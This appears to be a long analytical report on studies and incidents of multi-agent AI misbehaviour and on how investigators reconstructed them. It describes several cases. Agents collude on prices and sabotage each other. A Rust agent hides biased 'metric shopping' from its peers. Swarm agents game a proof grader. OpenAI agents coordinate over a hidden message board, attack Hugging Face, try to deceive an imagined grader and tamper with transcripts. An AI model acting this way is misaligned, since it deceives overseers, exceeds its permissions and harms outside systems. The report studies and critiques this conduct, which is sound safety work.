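The connected agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually dominate uncoordinated search. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how much the specialisation contributed.

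Coordination was harder when agents depended on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, which then had to be merged into the main version. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged a high proportion of their changes. An outsider who saw only the merge rates could easily conclude that the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had worked closely together.

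### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at once, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The agents would presumably have made the same choices alone, which shows how strongly a shared model can lead agents to act alike. If two of the 30 agents were picked at random, there was at least a 35% chance that they had chosen the same branch name. Matching usernames on two websites are likewise weak evidence of contact between agents, because agents running the same model may choose the same name independently.

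Identical choices can make a group of agents fail if they compete for the same resource. Checking often is a sensible way for one agent to get its job through a busy system, but it stops working when every agent does it. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with 30 automated requests per second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

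Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel started colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents without a direct channel matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

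The evidence for the first kind of collusion is clear, because the agents wrote down their agreement. Matching prices are much weaker evidence, because copies of one model with the same costs may choose the same price without reacting to each other. Textbook competition between identical sellers also leads to a single price, equal to their cost. A price well above cost would point to collusion, but Anthropic gives no price levels for this version. Its interpretation is still plausible, since Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive level in their academic pricing experiments.

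### Groups that fail to combine what they know

In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two investments. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but the facts that only individual agents knew should have led the group to choose the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran the experiment 400 times per model.

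Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of runs. Groups on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence, but the groups failed to pool it. With 400 runs, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 36% and 85%.

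Anthropic's experiment shows that groups do worse than one well-informed agent, but not whether discussion helps or harms them, because the comparison doesn't include a vote without discussion. To take two invented figures, if agents that had never talked were right in 5% of runs, discussion would have helped every group, although not enough. If they were right in 40%, discussion would have made most groups worse.

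More trust between agents would not be a simple solution, because an agent that trusts everyone will believe a liar. If it trusts only the majority, it will ignore a colleague who alone knows the decisive fact. In a companion test, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic argues that agents lack the institutions people use to manage trust, such as reputation and courts.

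### Three agents with conflicting instructions

The 120-run test imitates something Anthropic had seen in real use of its models. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had information about the others.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. Some locked their rivals out of the shared machine. Anthropic classified the conflict in each run as ending by force, by truce, by passivity (all but one agent gave up) or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all.

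Counting how the runs ended doesn't show how the agents got there. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic doesn't treat the more capable models as simply more cooperative, because they can also take forceful action more quickly.

Even a truce may not be what the users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how well their versions performed, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In one case, the agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The proposal would have looked fair to someone who could read only the messages.

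Anthropic created the conflict on purpose, so these shares do not indicate how often deployed agents end up in one.

### Cheating and whistleblowing at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind researchers published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had set out to study how a swarm collaborates, not cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

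The researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Once an agent had proved a statement, no other agent could get credit for it. The researchers warned in the prompt that any attempt to bypass the checks would be detected and earn nothing.

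The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. Then an agent named prover-theta found a flaw in the grading program that let it redefine the symbols in a hard problem's statement so that the statement became trivially true. Other agents came across its accepted proofs in the library and worked out the method. By 12:43 the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

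In his newsletter *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Clark lists four groups that the researchers identified. Exploiters (9%) ignored the rule against cheating. Converts (5%) hesitated and then cheated. Whistleblowers (24%) refused and took action, such as warning others or reporting the flaw. The remaining 62% never noticed the cheating because the problems ran out so quickly. Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 14 (37%) joined in and 24 resisted. That 37% is a better guide to how agents respond when they learn of an exploit than the 14% in the headline.

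Other agents were the first to notice the cheating. One, prover-beta, examined proofs in the library and told three peers that the proofs contained no mathematics. Another confirmed the flaw with a test file, decided not to exploit it and posted a public warning. Several sent complaints through a feedback channel meant for the organisers, but the researchers read these only after the run. Clark notes that the whistleblowers also had no way to remove a fraudulent proof or penalise whoever had submitted it.

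The logs suggest that the agents influenced one another rather than each finding the flaw separately, as copies of one model might have, since agents took the method from the library and wrote it into their own reference files. One agent that changed its mind concluded that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff" after its peers had cheated without consequences. Only five agents changed their minds, so this is better evidence of how an agent can do so than of how many will.

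Without the library, Prover-theta could still have cheated alone, but the other agents would have had to discover the flaw for themselves. The Next Web therefore goes too far in arguing that cutting off communication would only have removed the audit, not prevented the cheating. The researchers could test this by rerunning the task without the library, or by letting several agents earn credit for the same problem.

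It is also unclear how far the whistleblowing depended on the setting. One agent, prover-phi, suspected that the open problems were there to test its alignment. The Next Web calls this a correct guess, although it also reports that nobody had planned such a test. As in the simulated towns, such suspicions may have improved the agents' conduct. The whistleblowing did recur in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke.

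### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August 2026. It covers the testing environment, the warning signs from April onwards, the attacks on Hugging Face and on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and plans. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and used a software package server as an improvised message board. OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs to look for causes.

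OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. One explanation is frustration with an impossible task, but agents work longer on such tasks too, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning. It could separate the effects of frustration and time by giving agents solvable tasks that take equally long.

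Agents had already learned to use improvised channels during training. OpenAI believes this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the finished model.

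In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions. This is the most important result for outside researchers, because testing a product may show them almost nothing of what the same model does inside the company. For example, if an attack occurred in 10% of runs under laboratory conditions and 0.1% with the product's setup, an evaluator would need 29 runs in the laboratory to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, but about 3,000 with the product.

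OpenAI also states that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved this monitoring with the incident in mind, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. At the time, its reasoning monitors did not cover these tests, so full access to the logs was of little use for early warning.

Some of the disclosures are embarrassing for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using the message board. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. The technical report does not explain these decisions in depth, and OpenAI says it is reviewing its processes separately. The report says early signals "could have" led to a faster response, while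 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post from the same day, says they "should have".

Reporters had already complained about missing detail. In July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's short list with Hugging Face's 23 pages. When the full report came out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that it omitted the prompt given to the agents, any code and the real messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference.

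The companion post quotes agents' messages and reasoning, so the missing prompt is the more serious gap. Without it, readers cannot tell what the agents knew about the limits of their task. In the report, OpenAI explains the attack as agents trying to steal solutions. The post adds that many already had the right answer and were trying to satisfy a grader they had misunderstood, which fits what METR and Redwood Research found.

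### What outsiders could repeat

Anthropic describes its experiments in prose and mentions no release of prompts, code or logs. Outsiders could still rebuild most of the designs:

| Study | Possible through public interfaces? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 45-agent search for flaws | Partly | Safety filters may block the work, and Anthropic does not name the 15 projects |
| Identical choices | Yes, cheaply | Very little |
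| Pricing game | Yes | Exact prompts |
| Group decisions | Yes | The original scenarios, and 400 runs of four agents per model |
| Conflicting instructions | Yes, on isolated machines | Cost, and exact prompts |
| DeepMind's swarm | Yes, in principle | Rebuilding the flawed grader, and the cost of 100 agents |
| OpenAI's incident | No | The main model is unavailable |

These answers apply to publicly available models. Repeating the experiment on other models could confirm that groups fail to combine scattered facts, but it would not check the 85% figure for Mythos 5. The right model for DeepMind's study is available. *Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier* reports that Google has released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

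Safety filters can obstruct security research. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained attack commands. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own hardware.

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the July incident with the model that was responsible for most of it. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can only run indirect tests on other models, such as the one in which Eichhorn and colleagues left a note in a shared folder.

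### What companies choose to publish

A company decides which experiments to run and which results to release. This selection matters little for showing that a behaviour can occur, since one clear case is enough, but it matters much more for estimating how common the behaviour is and for comparing models. In several of Anthropic's tests, one of its newest models did best. That may well be accurate, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its new models do better.

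Findings deserve more trust when they go against the interest of the company reporting them, as many of these do. Anthropic reported that all of its tested models resorted to sabotage, and OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen the message board and let the test continue. Still, such admissions do not always harm the company. Showing that a model is dangerous also shows that it is capable, and OpenAI's report urges other organisations to adopt more AI for defence.

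The German wiki is the clearest case of selective disclosure. OpenAI employees had visited it in June, but the technical report of 26 August discussed the agents' message board on an internal server at length and gave no indication of a second one on the open internet. Outside researchers revealed the wiki nine days later.

Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both revealed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The attack may have prompted them to search their logs, or to publish what they already knew. Either way, the number of incidents reported in a given month is a poor measure of how many occurred.

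OpenAI itself wrote its September framework for reporting misalignment, and legal reporting requirements have gaps. In the European Union, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The main model in the July attack never went on the market. The EU's code of practice also sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

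Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. User privacy is a weaker objection than usual for internal tests, because the agents are not working for customers. Trade secrets are a stronger objection, but mainly to publishing the agents' reasoning text. Requiring companies to publish only prompts, actions and messages between agents would avoid most of that problem, and would have made public the prompt missing from OpenAI's report.

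## Outside investigators working on company records

A law of the kind Delangue wants would let outsiders read agents' actions and messages. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three people read its agents' private reasoning as well. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at the company studying how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Their report has 91 pages and OpenAI's own has 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

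### What the agents did

On 7 July, OpenAI began a round of ExploitGym tests with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw did not allow this. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all fetched software from the same package server. On the evening of 8 July, one agent with an impossible task left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

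METR reports that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had quickly found a way to compute the secret string for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the string. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running that check.

The agents set up large joint projects to deceive this imagined grader. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, because agents hoped to find clues there about how the grading worked. About 700 agents took part, some 95% of them running on an unreleased internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

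### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they collaborate?
- Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

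OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out three topics that METR had wanted such investigations to cover: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the agents' earlier use of improvised message boards in training, which had begun in May, and the part of their break-in to OpenAI's own systems that came after 13 July.

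The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for data, but they could not search the company's systems or run the internal model themselves. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to the internal model, but a model of similar size is not necessarily a reliable substitute.

METR took no payment. It did accept free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

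OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could describe these terms publicly and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They stated that, except where the report notes it, no redaction mattered to their conclusions.

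These terms were better than some METR had accepted before. For its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which examined OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. This meant OpenAI could block the whole post rather than only redact parts of it.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they had more data each time.

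| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Search for signs of the intrusion | Read selected runs and check small samples |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same search | Reconstruct times, trace messages, search every transcript for eight kinds of behaviour |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Mainly a search for the message board's address | Trace almost any message to an agent, search for twelve kinds of behaviour |

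Transcripts chosen for signs of an intrusion are useful for learning how it worked, but unreliable for estimating what share of the agents took part, because agents that stayed out of the attack are less likely to be included. The later search for the board's address avoided this problem by picking up any agent that had used the board, whatever the agent did there. The search rule was also simple enough for the investigators to judge what it might miss.

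The board also looked different in the complete data. At first the investigators had about 150,000 reconstructed entries, and late on the last day of the first visit they received about 1.2 million. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up for posting. Once the investigators had put the fragments back together, the total was a little over 70,000 messages and files, so counting the entries would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

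With 285 transcripts, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They had mistaken PHASEONE, a word that appeared all over the board, for a stage in some large project. The fuller set of transcripts showed that it was the name of two agents with the same task, one of which had handed its work over to the other. During its active periods, the second agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it, which is compatible with a true share of 15% to 49%. On the last visit, the investigators also found that agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small and obvious test.

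### Tracing messages to their authors

Coverage is hard to measure from transcripts alone, because a missing transcript leaves no visible gap in the others. The investigators could measure it because they also had the messages from the board, which came from a separate record. Their method had three steps:

1. Draw 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out pieces of files.
2. Have an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message.
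3. Take the share of successful searches as an estimate of coverage.

On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search traced only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly for the same 15 and traced six. It also searched for about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25%. After the third visit's data arrived, the investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages on any subject. They traced 93 to an exact action and 99 to an agent.

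A 95% interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The standard exact method gives these intervals:

| Sample | Traced | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 attack messages, first search | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| The same 15, OpenAI's search | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| About 300 attack messages, OpenAI's search | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| 100 messages in the final data, traced to an exact action | 93 (93%) | 86% to 97% |
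| 100 messages in the final data, traced to an agent | 99 (99%) | 94.6% to almost 100% |

Finding three out of 15 suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing, but the sample was too small to show whether the transcripts held a twentieth of it or nearly half. OpenAI's larger sample settled that question. The two searches of the same 15 messages also show that a failed search does not prove that a transcript is missing, since at least three of the twelve authors that the investigators failed to find were in their data.

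For the single miss in 100, the upper limit is the miss rate p at which one miss or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.025

The solution is about 5.4%, so at least 94.6% of messages probably came from agents in the data. METR's figure of "well over 95%" is reasonable as a best estimate, but a sample of 100 messages can't quite establish it. An AI agent did the searching, so a larger sample would have taken fairly little extra work. Three misses in 300 would have raised the lower limit to about 97%.

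The rows in METR's table of these results mistakenly add up to 101 messages instead of 100. The text describes 93 traced to an action, six more traced to an agent and one untraced. The table probably counts one message twice, because an automatic script sent it after its author's transcript ended. The table has separate rows for messages sent by scripts and messages written after a transcript ends. With either total, only one message had no known author.

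The early figures count only messages about the attack, so they are not quite comparable with the late ones, but the change from about a quarter to 99% is far too large to be explained by this difference. A bigger limitation is that the method counts messages rather than agents. One per cent of 70,000 messages is 700, which could have come from one agent or from 700 agents that each posted once. The method also does not cover agents that used only other channels, but OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server, and the investigators' searches suggested that little of it took place elsewhere.

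Even when investigators could identify an agent, they did not always have its full record. Some transcripts end early. Others are missing a section because the agent's working environment reset to an earlier state, which also erased part of the agent's memory. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending. Allowing for such gaps, METR thinks it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

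OpenAI's original selection was surprisingly inefficient. Its targeted search for signs of an intrusion picked out 285 transcripts, which covered only 25% to 30% of the messages about that intrusion. A random sample of 285 from the final set would have covered about 22% on average, since 285 is about 22% of that set.

Measuring coverage also seems to have improved the investigators' access. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling it would take too long. In their next draft, on 7 August, they reported that the existing transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked this, got a similar result and invited them back to analyse a fuller set.

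### Putting events in order

To show that one agent influenced another, investigators need to know which acted first. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. (Often it could do so only because it had internet access that it was not supposed to have.) They then spread the actions between two such moments evenly:

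t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the action's position among those steps. If an agent saw the clock at 12:00 and again at 12:10, with 20 steps in between, its fifth step gets the time 12:02:30. This will be wrong if the third step was a program that ran for eight minutes.

To test the method, the investigators hid each known time in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

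Timing errors of a few minutes would not change the order of the main events. At about 09:40 on 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found online. At about 04:40 the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files, and another agent reproduced it and posted the instructions. About 20% of agents were then taking part in the attack. That share began to climb steeply at around 06:00, and eventually more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part.

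The sequence is strong evidence of contact between the agents. A shared model can explain why so many agents were willing to join, but not why they joined in the hours after one agent's discovery, using the method it had posted. But other agents had set up a separate message board on the same server about five hours before the main board was founded, and the main board's founder did not know about it, so the idea of leaving messages there probably came from tendencies that the copies shared. Contact began to matter once they had found each other.

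The timestamps are less reliable where events were close together. Several agents seem to have succeeded with one technique before the agent whose version spread. METR suggests that the earlier agents may not have advertised their work well, or that the timestamps may be wrong.

In another case, the investigators could compare the timing of events against a small baseline. An agent warned the others to abandon a risky experiment because the volunteers, who were running it on themselves, had gone silent. The records show that seven agents stopped in the five minutes before the warning, and that no more than four stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment had stopped the seven agents, but coincidence seems unlikely.

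Experiments in which an agent ended its own run to learn how the system would respond are also the best evidence for METR's view that the group reached goals that even long-lived agents could not have reached alone. Most of those goals have no baseline, because the investigators could not run the internal model in isolation to see how far one agent would get. But an agent that ends its own run can't use what it learns, so these experiments could only help other agents. Some agents recruited volunteers for them whose budgets were nearly exhausted.

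### Searching the transcripts for behaviour

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens (an invented figure), or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to run what they call classifier sweeps. They gave the model a description of one kind of behaviour, and it searched every transcript for matching entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, consulted some of the transcripts for context, and wrote up its conclusions.

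The investigators' access had to include computing capacity. On the first visit, OpenAI let them process 40 million tokens a minute, so one pass over transcripts of the hypothetical length would take more than an hour. By the third visit, the limit was 400 million tokens a minute, which would cut the time to under seven minutes.

The figure of 700 attackers comes from a sweep that counted every agent that did anything clearly aimed at the attack, such as searching the web for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so some of the 700 may never have entered Hugging Face's systems. Such counts can depend heavily on definitions. A sweep based on a narrow reading of its instructions found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%.

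In another sweep, the investigators looked for agents that tried to warn a human about what was happening. They found between three and six that briefly considered it, but none that did it. In Google DeepMind's swarm, 24 of 100 agents refused to cheat and took action. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models and tasks differed and DeepMind's agents had a feedback channel for complaints. Missed cases also matter more for a count of zero than for a count of 700. A sweep that overlooks one case in ten would still get the larger figure roughly right, but it could easily miss a lone whistleblower. The investigators know that at least one of their sweeps missed several cases of the behaviour it was meant to find.

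The investigators also ran out of time to read much of what the sweeps produced. They made little use of three of the twelve sweeps, two of which concerned large joint projects and team structures. Other parts of the investigation covered both subjects, but anyone studying emergent behaviour would want the results of these two sweeps most.

### AI analysts and their errors

The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such mistakes.

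GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second AI analyst review the case, and it wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. This is a serious weakness in a study of group behaviour, because researchers often need to know whether agents have come to treat each other's approval as permission. As with TerraLingua's AI Anthropologist, a second reading by the same model does little to correct a bias that both readings share.

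The analysts might also have been deceiving the investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading transcripts full of cooperating agents might have encouraged it to protect them. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that the investigators do not believe it deceived them but cannot confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI.

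Repeating a few of the sweeps with another company's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI would probably not have wanted to send raw reasoning text to a competitor, but running an open-weight model on its own hardware would have avoided that problem. The investigators could also have labelled a random set of short passages by hand and measured how often the analysts agreed with those labels. Without such checks, findings based on exact records, such as who posted a message and when, deserve considerably more confidence than descriptions of what agents wanted.

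### The dispute over the terms

Critics say that three people and six days were far too few, and that the agreed dates excluded some of the most alarming events. They also argue that a company that can redact a report and decide whether its authors return has editorial control over it. Some think that the report should not count as independent, and that OpenAI has gained a reputation for openness without submitting to real scrutiny.

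METR admits in its report that the investigators knew, while writing, that they might discourage other developers from giving outsiders access, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They also corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions. They think that outside researchers are very valuable early on, while the company is still investigating, and that OpenAI readily provided access to staff and data. METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents".

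The criticism that the investigation was too short is convincing, because the investigators could draw no confident conclusions after the two days originally planned. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier said a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner. By that standard, the six-day investigation was a good first stage, but it would set a much better precedent if a longer one followed.

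Editorial control seems to have done less damage than critics fear. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes OpenAI's own report as disappointing and mostly a confirmation of known facts, and finds the outside report far more alarming. OpenAI evidently did not use its redaction rights to make the agents look harmless. But readers have to take the investigators' word that nothing important is missing, and a change of emphasis, unlike a redaction, is not visible.

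The investigation's scope probably protected OpenAI more than the redactions did. Most of what the report reveals concerns the agents. The scope excluded questions about why staff let the tests continue or whether the safeguards were adequate, so OpenAI had no need to redact the answers. It also limited what the public learned about the agents. For example, the investigation did not cover the German wiki.

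One critic goes further and argues that the investigators should have withdrawn because they lacked the records of how the agents first began to collaborate. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. But OpenAI says that it moved to a fresh copy of the package server that day, which erased the earlier messages. The agents that started on 7 July had to find each other again, and the investigators had the transcript of the agent that founded the main board. They could therefore explain how this group formed, but not why the model was so ready to form one. That depends on the model's training, and OpenAI excluded the question and redacted some details of the training.

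If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would also have had only OpenAI's account. Their work improved that account, since OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis. But this influence also means that the two reports don't fully corroborate each other. OpenAI also chose and supplied the investigators' data and read their drafts. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. Hugging Face's records are a more independent check and, like the transcripts, show that the agents lost access on 13 July.

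The argument from precedent is reasonable as long as companies are free to refuse access, because a harsher report might have been the last of its kind. But the same argument will apply to every later investigation, so investigators who rely on invitations will always have a reason to hold back. In *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*, Arnold and Llerena call for an agency that can investigate AI incidents fully. If such an agency had legal powers to obtain records, its investigators would not have to worry about being invited back.

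## Combining partial evidence into one account

Legal powers would give investigators fuller records, but someone would still have to judge how strongly each record supports a claim. Triangulation means testing one claim with several methods that are likely to have different errors. If an experiment and market data support the same conclusion, a flaw that explains one result will probably not explain the other. The second result adds little if the same flaw could have produced both.

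Suppose a claim about a group of agents starts at odds of 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. Two investigators then report that the claim is true, and each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, both count in full:

1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%. If the second investigator repeated the first, the odds are multiplied by three only once, so they rise to 1 to 3, or 25%.

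Even occasional copying weakens a second report as evidence. Suppose each investigator, working alone, would report the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, but half the time the second investigator copies the first. After a first positive report, the second is also positive with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, and the probability reaches 31%.

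Repeated reports of the same event can be hard to recognise. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with at least three entries on the takeover of the German wiki, all with AI-written summaries. The edits began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the event to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) to May 2023. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, combines the wiki takeover with the attack on Hugging Face. A researcher who counted entries could easily record three incidents in three different years.

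Sources are most useful together when each supplies something the other lacks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that the message board in the Hugging Face attack made agents more capable. It supports this with the reasoning of an OpenAI agent that used other agents' exploits, and with an Anthropic experiment that counted the flaws found by connected and separate agents. The reasoning comes from a real attack but has no baseline. Anthropic's experiment provides one, although its connected agents were also freer to choose where to search. Together they are good evidence that agents can benefit from each other's exploits, but not of how much they benefit.

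### Price coordination

The claim that agents coordinate prices without being told to is a good test of triangulation, because academics, a company and economists studying real markets have all produced evidence on it.

| | Academic experiments by Fish and colleagues | Anthropic's experiment | German petrol stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | A few simulated firms | Three to eight agents | Real stations, with the clearest results where there were two |
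| Software | Language models | Anthropic's own language models | Pricing software that spread around 2017 |
| Contact between sellers | Through prices | A private channel in one version, public listings in another | Through prices, as far as anyone knows |
| Speed | Quick | Explicit agreement by the third round | Margins began to rise after about a year |
| Told to collude? | No | Told to maximise profit | Unknown |
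| Best alternative explanation | The wording of the prompt | Copies of one model with equal costs choose the same price | New owners or policies that also raised margins |

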